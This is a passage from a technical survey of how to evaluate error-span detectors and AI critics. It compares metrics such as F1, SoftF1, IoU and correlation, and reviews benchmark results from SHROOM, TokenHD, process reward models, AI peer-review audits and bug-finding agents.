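The official F1 of the quality-estimation task at WMT, the yearly machine-translation conference, is an overlap measure of this kind, with reduced credit for a mark of the wrong severity. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* that if the annotators marked nothing, a critic gets 0 whether it flags one minor error or many major ones. The first critic is arguably much closer to the truth. Lyu and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because translation systems produce more and more perfect translations. F1 is also 0 whenever the critic and the annotators both marked errors but none of their marks overlap, however many characters the critic flagged.

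Their replacement, SoftF1, measures the distance between the two sets of marks relative to the length of the text. Each character gets a severity of 1 inside a major error, 0.5 inside a minor error and 0 elsewhere. Let L be the number of characters, c the sum of the critic's severities, s the sum of the reference severities, and d the sum of the absolute differences between the two, character by character. Then

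SoftP = 1 − d / (L + c)

SoftR = 1 − d / (L + s)

and SoftF1 is the harmonic mean of SoftP and SoftR.

Lyu and colleagues tested both measures on human annotations from WMT's 2024 metrics task. They treated each annotation as the correct answer and edited a copy of it up to six times in a row, either adding false error spans or deleting real ones. Each edit takes the copy further from the original, so its score should fall every time. When the original contained errors, both measures fell after every edit. When the original was empty, SoftF1 fell after every added error, but F1 fell after only 17.3% of about 820,000 additions, or roughly one in six, because it dropped to 0 at the first false error and could not go any lower.

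The test shows that SoftF1 moves in the right direction, but not how far it moves or how a miss compares with a false alarm. The next table shows both for an invented text of 100 characters.

| Reference | Critic's flags | IoU | F1 | SoftF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major error, 10 characters | The exact error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Major error, 10 characters | Half of the error | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Major error, 10 characters | The error and 20 characters around it | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
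| Major error, 10 characters | None | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Major error, 10 characters | 10 wrong characters | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Empty | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | One minor error, 10 characters | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Empty | Major errors, 60 characters in all | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

The last two rows show the problem SoftF1 fixes. The fourth row shows SoftF1's opposite weakness, which is that a critic can miss the major error completely and still score 0.90. With d = 10, SoftP is 1 − 10/100 = 0.900 and SoftR is 1 − 10/110 = 0.909. The score rises with the length of the text, so the same miss in a 1,000-character text would score 0.99.

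A total miss also scores higher than the third row, where the critic found the error but flagged too much around it. With these lengths, an empty list scores higher whenever the critic flags more than 11 surplus characters. This order is wrong for a supervisor, because a flag on the whole sentence would have led a reader to the error. SoftF1 also compresses the differences between critics. In one decoding experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a model averaged 0.92 on SoftF1 and 0.48 on F1. They caution that SoftF1 favours their own decoding method, which uses the same formula to choose among candidate annotations.

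### Hard and soft labels in the SHROOM tasks

Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 shared task on hallucinated spans, scored hard and graded output separately. For the task, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (*SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025) collected answers from 38 language models in 14 languages. At least three annotators compared each answer with a Wikipedia page and highlighted the fewest characters one would have to change or delete to correct the answer.

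The organizers scored hard labels by IoU against the majority's marks. For soft labels, they computed the Spearman correlation within each answer between the system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who had marked it. This correlation is 1 if both rank the characters in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When a team submitted only one kind of label, the organizers derived the other, either by flagging every character with a probability above 0.5 or by giving flagged characters a probability of 1 and the rest 0.

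Flags submitted as ones and zeros can do well on the graded measure. *HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes a system that submitted its single model's flags in this form. It ranked fourth in English, with an IoU of 0.57 and a correlation of 0.54. To see why, suppose that three annotators all mark the same 10 characters of a 100-character answer, and one of them also marks 10 neighbouring characters.

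| Critic's flags | Correlation | IoU, majority marks (2025) | IoU, any annotator's marks (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 unanimous characters | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All 20 marked characters | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A critic that flags all 20 marked characters gets a nearly perfect correlation, although its scores do not distinguish the characters every annotator marked from those only one marked. Most of the correlation comes from separating marked characters from the 80 that nobody marked. Under the 2025 rules, the flags that are best for correlation are worse for IoU, so a team with only one set of flags had to favour one measure.

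Systems that did well on one measure sometimes did badly on the other. ATLANTIS won the Spanish ranking with an IoU of 0.53 but had a correlation of 0.01. HalluSearch had a Spanish IoU of only 0.39 but reached a correlation of 0.45 using ones and zeros as its scores. ATLANTIS would probably have had a higher correlation if it had also submitted its flags as scores. In English, HausaNLP had a correlation of 0.42 and an IoU of 0.03. A detector can produce such a result if it ranks characters reasonably well but rarely scores any above 0.5.

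*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* made soft labels by imitating the annotators. It ran five systems and set each span's probability to the share of systems that flagged it. On average, this raised the correlation by about 5% and lowered IoU by about 5%.

The 2026 edition covered answers about images in four languages. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) changed IoU to compare the characters that at least one annotator marked with those the system gave a probability above zero. In the example, flagging all 20 characters is now better on both measures. But a detector that never outputs exactly zero counts as flagging the whole text. The detector in the pen problem gave every token in the table at least 0.04, so anyone submitting its output would have had to set the low scores to zero first.

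Correlation needs a further rule because it is undefined when all values in one of the two rankings are equal, as happens when a text is clean or a critic flags nothing. In 2025, a system got 1 on a clean text if it gave every character the same probability, and 0 otherwise. So a critic with an empty list got 1, but so did a system that scored every character at 0.9. A detector whose scores varied between 0.01 and 0.02 got 0, although it had correctly found almost no risk anywhere. The 2026 rule gives 1 if the system and the annotators agree on whether the text contains any hallucination, and 0 if they disagree. This removes the credit for a uniform 0.9 on a clean text, but a detector with small, varying scores presumably still gets 0, so correlation favours hard labels on clean texts.

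### What annotator disagreement measures

A soft label of one third means that one annotator in three marked the character, not that the character has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Suppose an answer contains "in the year 1998" and the year is false. If all three annotators mark "1998" and one also marks "in the year", the extra words get one third, although nobody doubts where the factual error is. An error that all three overlook gets 0. Annotators can disagree because they are unsure of the facts, have different ideas about boundaries, or are careless, and the label alone is not enough to tell which. In 2025, Vázquez and colleagues found genuine disagreement about where hallucinations begin and end.

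The organizers measured agreement by taking every character that at least one annotator marked and averaging the share of annotators who marked it. On the test sets, this average ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. Part of the gap comes from the number of annotators, which was higher in English, Spanish and Chinese. A character marked by a single annotator scores one third when there are three annotators but one twelfth when there are twelve. When the organizers drew smaller groups from the same annotators, agreement rose, but not enough to explain the whole difference.

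The UCSC team labelled the English validation set themselves and compared their marks with the official ones. Members averaged an IoU of 0.43 and a correlation of 0.40. Their best automatic system reached 0.57 and 0.55, which they describe as better than human accuracy. They suspect that members did worse because they lacked the exact reference pages and may have followed different guidelines. The system predicted the official marks better than the team's members did, but for these reasons the result is weaker evidence that it was better at recognizing false statements.

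Like AUROC, the correlation depends only on the order of the scores, although Vázquez and colleagues describe it as measuring how well systems are calibrated to human judgments. The organizers compute it within each answer, so it doesn't measure whether scores are comparable between answers. A detector could give its highest scores to the safest answers and still have a perfect correlation on each one. A supervisor deciding which answers to review first needs a measure that compares answers with each other.

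### Separate scores for wrong and correct outputs

Min and colleagues report TokenHD's results on wrong solutions separately from those on correct ones. A correct solution has no erroneous tokens, so recall and AUROC are undefined. Its F1 is 1 if the critic flags nothing and 0 otherwise, so the average F1 over correct solutions is the share that the critic left unmarked. On wrong solutions, F1 reflects both how much of the error the critic found and how much it flagged needlessly.

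A single average mixes these two abilities in proportions that depend on the benchmark. Suppose a critic leaves 60% of clean texts unmarked and has an average F1 of 0.5 on texts with errors. The next table compares this critic with a program that never flags anything.

| Share of clean texts | Critic's average F1 | Average F1 for never flagging |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
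| 80% | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The program scores higher than the critic once more than about 56% of the texts are clean. As models improve and more of their outputs are correct, a single average gives increasingly high scores to empty lists, even though the program never helps a supervisor find an error.

SHROOM-Visions included a baseline that always returns an empty list. According to the 2026 overview, items with empty predictions or references get an IoU of 1. This rule must require both lists to be empty, because otherwise the baseline would have scored 1 on every item. It scored 0.155 in English, where annotators had marked nothing in 15.48% of the items. The baseline scored 0.013 on the English texts that people had written with deliberate errors and 0.296 on randomly sampled model answers, only because the share of texts without marked errors differed.

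The best English system had an IoU of 0.49, of which up to 0.155 could be credit for marking nothing in clean texts. Vázquez and colleagues also report that 31.8% of the participating systems' English predictions were empty, about twice the share of clean texts. Even if every clean text had received an empty prediction, the rest would cover at least 19% of the texts with errors. For Chinese, the same calculation gives at least 27%. The average scores don't show these total misses, and Vázquez and colleagues suggest that future evaluations add a separate measure for empty predictions.

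L1cache and SKstars had nearly the same average correlation in the English ranking, 0.37 and 0.36, but their results differed widely between the two samples. On the human-written texts, almost all of which contain an error, SKstars led with 0.47 against 0.30. On the random sample, where about 30% of the texts are error-free, L1cache led with 0.44 against 0.32. The samples differ in other ways too, so the share of error-free texts may not fully explain the reversal.

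### Which metric suits which use

A supervisor who uses flags to decide which outputs to review needs to know the share of wrong outputs with at least one flag and the share of correct outputs with none. The first share shows directly how often the critic leaves a wrong output unflagged, which an average F1 on wrong outputs does not.

For an editor who corrects the marked passages, overlap matters more, so IoU or F1 on texts with errors is suitable. The version averaged over spans is better if a short error can do as much harm as a long one. SoftF1 is useful on clean texts, where it distinguishes one minor false alarm from many major ones. On texts with errors, it is a poor choice unless ordinary F1 accompanies it, because it gives a high score to a total miss. The jump in F1 also matters if a training procedure uses F1 as a reward, because a critic that reduces ten false alarms on a clean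 text to one gets no credit.

Correlation with annotator shares suits systems meant to predict what a group of readers would mark. A supervisor who sets a threshold by weighing the harm of a missed error against that of a false flag needs calibrated scores, which a system that locates errors well may not provide. Abebe and Moslem (2026) report in *SpanCalib-VLM* that models fine-tuned to write out the hallucinated spans locate them well but are overconfident, while classifiers that label each token are better calibrated but miss more spans. Ranking by overlap alone would favour the models that write out spans, even for a supervisor who needs calibrated scores.

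## Benchmark tests: flagging critics against per-token detectors

Min and colleagues tested critics and detectors on the same solutions, and which did better depended on the metric. GPT-4o-mini, the policy model (the model whose output the other systems check), wrote two solutions to each problem in four sets: Math-500, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME (an American school competition), and the mathematics part of OlympiadBench. The four critics were o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and R1-Qwen3-8B, the distilled model that quoted least accurately. Min and colleagues built the TokenHD detectors from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them on about 49,000 solutions that the same four critics had annotated.

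Two more capable models, GPT-5 and o3, provided the reference labels. Min and colleagues averaged the models' marks and counted a token as wrong if the average exceeded 0.5. The table compares the strongest critic with the largest detector, and each cell lists o4-mini's result first. F1, AUROC and AUPRC cover only solutions with errors. The last column is the percentage of tokens left unflagged in correct solutions.

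| Benchmark | F1 at threshold 0.5 | AUROC | AUPRC | Unflagged in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 71.4 / 64.6 | 0.849 / 0.888 | 0.691 / 0.754 | 99.9 / 98.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 67.7 / 63.6 | 0.788 / 0.874 | 0.591 / 0.736 | 100 / 98.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.1 / 68.9 | 0.823 / 0.895 | 0.609 / 0.801 | 100 / 95.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 70.3 / 68.5 | 0.829 / 0.900 | 0.642 / 0.776 | 99.8 / 97.6 |

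On all four benchmarks, the critic has the higher F1 and the detector has the higher AUROC and AUPRC. Part of this reversal comes from the format, since a yes-or-no critic has only one threshold. Such a critic's AUROC is (r + 1 − f) / 2, where r is its recall and f is its false-alarm rate. On Math-500, o4-mini's AUROC of 0.849 means that its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate by 0.70, so it flagged at least 70% of the erroneous tokens. The same calculation gives at least 41% for GPT-4.1. A yes-or-no critic with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 would match the detector, with an AUROC of 0.89.

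The threshold of 0.5 may lower the detector's F1. With calibrated probabilities, F1 is highest when the detector flags tokens whose risk exceeds half of that maximum F1, here about one third. TokenHD's training loss inflates low risks, and with the weights from the earlier example, a risk of one third corresponds to a score of about 0.82. Min and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 for both the detector's scores and the reference labels. On Math-500 this changed F1 by about one point at most, so small adjustments would not close the gap to o4-mini. The detector's F1 at the default setting was 60.7 in that check, four points lower than in the main comparison, and they do not explain the difference.

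### False alarms on correct solutions

The detector flags more text in correct solutions than o4-mini does, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC reflects. The rates in the last column of the table look close only because they are percentages of tokens, not of solutions. Suppose correct solutions have 500 tokens and a false flag covers 13 of them. TokenHD-8B flags 1.29% of the tokens on Math-500, or about 6.5 per solution, so up to half of the correct solutions could carry a false flag. For o4-mini, which flags 0.07%, the same calculation gives less than 3%. The real shares depend on how the false flags cluster. The perfect scores on AIME are based on few solutions, because each edition has 30 problems and GPT-4o-mini solves only some of them.

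Larger detectors improve mainly by raising fewer false alarms. F1 on Math-500 rises only from 63.6 for the smallest detector to 64.6 for the largest, while the share of tokens flagged in correct solutions falls from 5.2% to 1.3%. Even the smallest detector has a higher F1 than GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and R1-Qwen3-8B on every benchmark. QwQ-32B, which has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest detector, scores 55.1 on Math-500.

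### What the reference leaves out

The reference labels merge the marks of two critics, GPT-5 and o3. Measured against the merged labels on Math-500, GPT-5's marks have an F1 of 86.7 and o3's have 82.0, so the two critics disagree about a good deal of the text. Human raters gave the mathematics and science labels 4.63 out of 5, with a slightly lower score for completeness than for accuracy. The raters judged existing marks with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may have missed some of the same errors as the critics.

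Errors that the labellers missed also affect which solutions the test includes. A solution counts as wrong only if the labellers marked something in it, and as correct only if they marked nothing and the final answer is right. The test therefore leaves out solutions with a wrong final answer in which the labellers found no error. Other critics are probably most likely to find nothing in these solutions too, so the results probably understate total misses for every system.

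The critics date from 2025, and a newer flagging critic could well beat o4-mini. GPT-5 would be an obvious candidate, but its marks are part of the reference. AUROC and AUPRC also don't test calibration, since they depend only on the order of the scores.

### Format or training?

The comparison changes both the method and the training, because Min and colleagues trained the detectors for this task but only prompted the critics. Training made a large difference. On Math-500, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 49.5 when prompted as a critic, and the detector trained from it reached 64.6. For the smallest model, F1 rose from 9.9 to 63.6.

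Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained both kinds of system on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people marked claims that the source text does not support. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to write a list of faulty spans, which could be empty. LettuceDetect, a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters, learned to label each token. Yamada and Arase's own method, also with 0.4 billion parameters, hides one output token at a time and flags it if the model cannot recover it confidently from the source. The table gives percentages of characters.

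| Task and measure | Llama, writes spans | LettuceDetect | Hidden-token method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, precision | 45.0 | 66.9 | 40.9 |
| Answers, recall | 35.6 | 62.1 | 82.7 |
| Answers, F1 | 39.8 | 64.4 | 54.8 |
| Summaries, precision | 64.1 | 60.2 | 42.8 |
| Summaries, recall | 37.9 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Summaries, F1 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 40.3 |

The token classifier is far better on answers, while the span writer, which is twenty times larger, is only slightly better on summaries. The hidden-token method has the highest recall on both tasks and would suit a supervisor who can tolerate false alarms on answers. On summaries, each of the three systems leaves more than 60% of the unsupported text unmarked.

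### Other writers and other tasks

TokenHD was trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematical solutions, and its performance depends on how closely new text resembles them. Min and colleagues report that it holds up on mathematics by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, and on physics, general science and finance questions, where its F1 is about 65. Its F1 also varies little with length, from 61.0 on solutions under 500 tokens to 63.7 on those over 1,000. But F1 drops from 64.6 to 41.4 on Math-500 solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On two programming benchmarks, its F1 is 49.4 and 41.3 for programs by GPT-4o-mini, and 22.4 and 27.6 for programs by Gemini.

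Adding code and Gemini's solutions to the training data only partly fixes this. F1 on GPT-4o-mini's programs rises to 73.6 and 70.2, but the share of tokens flagged in correct programs also rises, from about 1% to between 5% and 6%. F1 on Gemini's mathematics rises only from 41.4 to 42.5, even though the new training data includes mathematics by Gemini.

Min and colleagues also tried merging the weights of separate mathematics and code detectors, which avoids retraining when new data arrives. The merged detectors did well on code but got worse at mathematics. One of them flagged about 73% of the tokens in Gemini's correct Math-500 solutions, which would make its flags useless there. A supervisor who changes the policy model therefore needs new labelled examples to check whether the detector still works.

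### Step scorers

Process reward models (PRMs) are the earlier models most similar to token detectors. They give one score to each step of a solution, usually a paragraph or a line of working. Min and colleagues compared TokenHD-8B with two PRMs from the Qwen2.5-Math family by giving each token the PRM's score for its step. The larger PRM, with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 34.6 on Math-500, compared with 64.6 for TokenHD-8B, and 21.6 on OlympiadBench mathematics, compared with 68.5. On science and finance questions, the larger PRM scored between 8 and 14.

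This conversion limits how well even a perfect PRM could do. Suppose a step has 60 tokens and 10 of them are wrong. A PRM that correctly identifies the faulty step flags all 60, so its recall is 1, its precision is 1/6 and its F1 is 0.29. If 30 of the 60 tokens are wrong, the best possible F1 is 0.67. The reference rubric specifies minimal spans, which lowers the limit further.

Min and colleagues call the conversion the most direct one available, and they are right that a PRM cannot locate an error within a step. But the gap of 30 to 57 points reflects both this coarseness and any difference in how well the systems recognize errors. The detector, unlike the PRMs, had also trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. A fairer test would include the reverse conversion, in which each step takes the highest score of its tokens and both systems try to identify faulty steps.

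An earlier benchmark, *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared PRMs with critics step by step, using 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. At least three experts checked each solution for its earliest faulty step, and the researchers added annotators until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of five annotators agreed, so the hardest cases may be missing. Systems had to identify the earliest faulty step or answer that there was none.

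Zheng and colleagues report F1 as the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with errors and one on correct solutions. Averaged over four problem sets, the best existing process reward model (PRM) scored 42.1, and one they trained on human step labels scored 56.5. The prompted critics GPT-4o, QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini scored 61.9, 71.5 and 87.9. These three beat the PRMs even when the unit was a whole step, but many smaller critics did worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that critics benefit from reasoning before they answer, and that several PRMs learned from unreliable labels. Those labels came from estimating how often a step leads to a correct final answer, but a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Experts found such steps in 51.8% of the correctly answered problems in the hardest set.

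The separate accuracies also show that some critics rarely flag anything. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B recognized 96.8% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 14.8% of the faulty ones. Llama-3.3-70B reached 94.6% and 43.3%, and o1-mini reached 95.1% and 83.5%. On faulty solutions, critics lost points both for flagging the wrong step and for flagging nothing.

Critics can also reject correct work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that when models checked formal-style proofs, wrongly rejecting a correct proof was the most common mistake at every level of ability. GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247.

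### Differences between tokens in one span

A hard label treats all tokens in a span alike, but some can be easier for a detector to recognize than others. Snel and Oh (2025) examined this difference in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using RAGTruth answers from three Llama 2 models and one Mistral model. They recomputed the probabilities each model had assigned to possible next tokens and derived signs of error from them, such as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

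For the first token of a span, entropy separated wrong tokens from correct ones with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens, every signal had an AUROC only slightly above the chance level of 0.5, probably because those tokens follow naturally from the first. For example, once a model has written the first part of a wrong name, it can complete the name with little uncertainty.

A single AUROC for all erroneous tokens averages out this difference. In a span of seven tokens, about the median length in the study, one token at 0.8 and six at 0.52 give an average of 0.56. A supervisor who saw only that average would conclude that entropy is nearly useless, although it can help find where an error begins. Snel and Oh found that its accuracy on first tokens varied widely between answers, so it is unreliable even there.

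The pattern may not hold for TokenHD, which reads a finished text and does not rely on the writer's uncertainty. Its spans also begin in different places, because the critic's prompt asks for complete passages. The first token of a span is therefore often harmless, like "Ten" in "Ten percent of 24 is 2.8".

A detector's scores can be smoothed across neighbouring tokens. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal state at each token with and without the retrieved source documents, and uses the difference to predict whether the token is unsupported. The raw scores tend to peak at isolated tokens, whereas human annotators mark continuous spans, so *CORTEX* smooths the scores by assuming that a token has the same label as its neighbour with probability 0.993. Taken alone, this assumption implies runs of about 143 tokens with the same label, though the raw scores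 can end a run sooner.

Smoothing improved agreement with the annotations, but it also changed the meaning of the scores. A high smoothed score means the token probably lies in a passage an annotator would mark, even if the token itself is correct. Smoothed scores suit a reader who wants whole phrases highlighted, but a program that replaces only an incorrect number would need the raw scores.

### Naming the right error

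A critic can correctly conclude that an output is wrong and still flag the wrong passage. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately. Its five datasets cover medicine, graduate-level science, mathematics, Python programs, and a mix of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded the location or nature of the error. Models had to decide whether a solution was flawed and then describe the flaw. A Claude model judged whether the description matched the expert's.

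The best model on the medical questions had an F1 of 0.94 for judging whether solutions were correct, and it named the error the expert had identified in 80% of the flawed solutions. On the graduate-level science questions, the figures were 0.80 and 69%. The F1 scores cannot be compared directly with the percentages, because F1 here treats correct solutions as the positive class, but comparisons between models are clearer. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse than both at naming the error.

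The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a Python program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when they lead to a wrong conclusion. Disagreement about the errors also lowers such scores. When o3 received both the correct and the flawed version of a science solution, its account of the first error matched the author's in only 78.5% of cases.

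Recchia and colleagues note that the leading models matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. The human comparison was sometimes weak, since a single clinician set the medical baseline. Many of the flaws were also artificial, and real errors may be distributed differently.

A span critic can be right that an output is wrong but flag the wrong passage. That output still counts as caught when the measure is the share of wrong outputs with at least one flag, so this measure can overstate the critic's usefulness. A misplaced flag helps a supervisor who will redo the whole task, but it can mislead an editor who checks only the marked passage.

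### How many errors current models find

Coverage varies widely in recent tests on long documents. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to an abstract that contradicted the paper, and each altered copy contained four. The reviewers were models given either a one-sentence request or detailed instructions, and agents with tools. One agent, Skepthical, combines models from three companies with computer algebra, code and automatic retrieval of cited papers. The table shows coverage and the share of flags on unaltered copies that the adjudicators judged clearly false.

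| Reviewer | Papers | Inserted errors found | Flags judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | Astrophysics | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | Astrophysics | 61.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | Astrophysics | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | Astrophysics | 53.3% | 5.2% |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | Machine learning | 11.1% | 3.5% |
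| GPT-5.5, one sentence | Machine learning | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | Machine learning | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | Machine learning | 76.7% | 4.0% |

A critic can raise few false flags and still miss most errors. With the short prompt, Gemini's flags were nearly always reasonable, but it missed almost nine in ten of the inserted errors. With detailed instructions it found 51.1%, so coverage depends partly on the prompt. Coverage and the rate of false flags also vary with the kind of error. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found about 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the misrepresented citations. Across the leading systems, 30% of the flags on mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the flags on general issues.

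The unaltered papers contained errors too, so a flag on one of them was not necessarily a false alarm. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. The adjudicators judged only about three of these clearly false, and the others were real problems or ambiguous cases. With this many flags, a supervisor cannot tell good papers from bad ones by checking whether Skepthical raised any, and the misses that matter are those where it flags some of a paper's errors but not others. Zubeldia and colleagues checked every reviewer's mathematics flags with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have favoured Skepthical.

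Inserted errors may also be easier for models to find than natural ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that a model asked to invent errors may choose ones that other models easily notice. An audit for that benchmark found 82.5% of the inserted errors valid, but this does not show that they resemble the mistakes scientists make.

Detection rates for natural errors in research mathematics seem to be lower than the best rates for inserted errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of 29 errors in 26 papers on mathematics and computer science. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. Even with eight runs per paper, the verifiers missed roughly 40% of the known errors and reported several others per paper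 that matched no correction. Some of those may be real errors that the authors never announced, so the measured precision is a lower bound. The same caution applies to SPOT, the collection used in the Google test, because its scoring counts every unmatched finding as false, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026).

High confidence does not remove false alarms either. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged proposed answers without seeing the reasoning. Of the answers it rejected with high confidence, only 78.4% were wrong. A critic's memory of earlier rounds can also affect its verdicts. On one problem in *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, a critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted seven incomplete versions of a solution, while a fresh critic rejected all seven.

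In software, a critic's coverage depends heavily on how much code it has to search. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave review agents individual code changes, with a median of 189 lines, that had each introduced a known bug. Claude Opus 5 described the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%, so measurements like these go out of date quickly. Scores were up to 25.5 points lower on a company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. Yang and colleagues measured only recall, so their result does not show how many of the other comments were wrong.

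*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) instead asked agents to search 20 whole repositories, which averaged 57,000 lines. It compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents that received a repository in one piece found less than 1% of these bugs. With the files split into small groups and a separate session for each group, the best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, found 20.8%. Only 6.7% of its findings matched one of the 2,457 bugs.

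This precision is low partly because the maintainers had not fixed every bug, which left the reference incomplete. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect search for the bugs maintainers would eventually fix could reach a precision of only 26% to 47%. A panel of models tried to reproduce a sample of the findings and confirmed about 85% of them, though the share was 64% to 73% for three weaker models. In a blind check by hand, Paina and colleagues agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings that both sides could decide. Most of the unmatched findings were therefore real bugs, and the agents' false-alarm rate was much lower than one would infer from the precision.

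Spending more on the search raised recall without changing precision much. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased recall from 5.3% to 17.3% and the cost from 8 to 131 dollars, while precision stayed near 7%. Additional searches may still leave the same gaps, because the agents all reported similar kinds of bugs, with too many arithmetic slips and too few missing cases compared with what maintainers fix. Within the same kind of bug, repeated runs of Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

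## Experiments that turn flags into scores and scores into flags

A supervisor can get graded scores from a yes-or-no critic by running it several times. Min and colleagues do this to make training labels for TokenHD. Each critic annotates the same solution C times, and a token's score is the share of runs that flagged it. With eight runs, the score can take nine values instead of two, but the critic uses eight times as much compute.

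If each run independently catches a particular error with probability q, all C runs miss it with probability (1 − q)^C. More runs don't help if q = 0, but at q = 0.3, a single run misses the error 70% of the time, while all eight runs miss it only about 6% of the time.

The gain depends on which scores the supervisor acts on. If the supervisor flags only tokens that score above 0.5, at least five of the eight runs must catch the error. At q = 0.3 this happens only 6% of the time, so averaging with that threshold catches far fewer errors than a single run. Acting on any flag at all catches 94% of such errors but also includes every run's false alarms. If each run flags something in 2% of correct solutions, eight independent runs flag something in about 15% of them.

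Two critics with the same average coverage can benefit differently from repeated runs. One might catch each error with probability 0.3 per run. Another might catch half of the errors with probability 0.6 each and never catch the rest. Both find 30% of the errors on average in a single run, but after eight runs the first has found 94% and the second only 50%.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, a collection of 83 scientific papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, and ran each model they tested on it eight times. OpenAI's o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. If o3 had been equally likely to catch each error, four independent runs would have found about 56%.

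The shortfall suggests that o3 had almost no chance of catching some of the errors. In four runs it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the 27 duplicated or manipulated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker critic overall, found 44.4% of those images. The detection rates are out of date, but in this case adding a different critic caught errors that repeated runs of o3 missed.

### Combining several critics

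Min and colleagues average across critics as well as runs. The table gives the F1 of the combined marks on wrong solutions, measured against the labels from GPT-5 and o3.

| Critics | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 70.0 | 78.8 |

With equal weights, each additional weak critic makes the result worse. The threshold of 0.5 explains much of this. Each of four critics contributes at most 0.25 to a token's score, so a token exceeds the threshold only if at least three of them flag it in some of their runs. If two weak critics never flag an error, the combined marks miss it too, even if both strong critics flag it every time.

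Min and colleagues learned the weights on a small held-out set by minimizing the squared difference from the reference labels. The weights came to about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, leaving almost nothing for R1-Qwen3-8B. They were nearly the same on a second set of problems. With these weights, a flag from o4-mini alone is enough to pass the threshold, while the other three together reach only 0.40. An error that o4-mini never flags therefore stays unflagged at this threshold, whatever the other critics flag. Part of the gain may come from tokens passing the threshold more easily, and lowering the threshold for the equal weights might have achieved some of it.

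The weaker critics still helped, since a detector trained on the weighted labels did better than one trained on o4-mini's labels alone. Setting the weights requires reference labels, so a supervisor without any would have to guess the weights.

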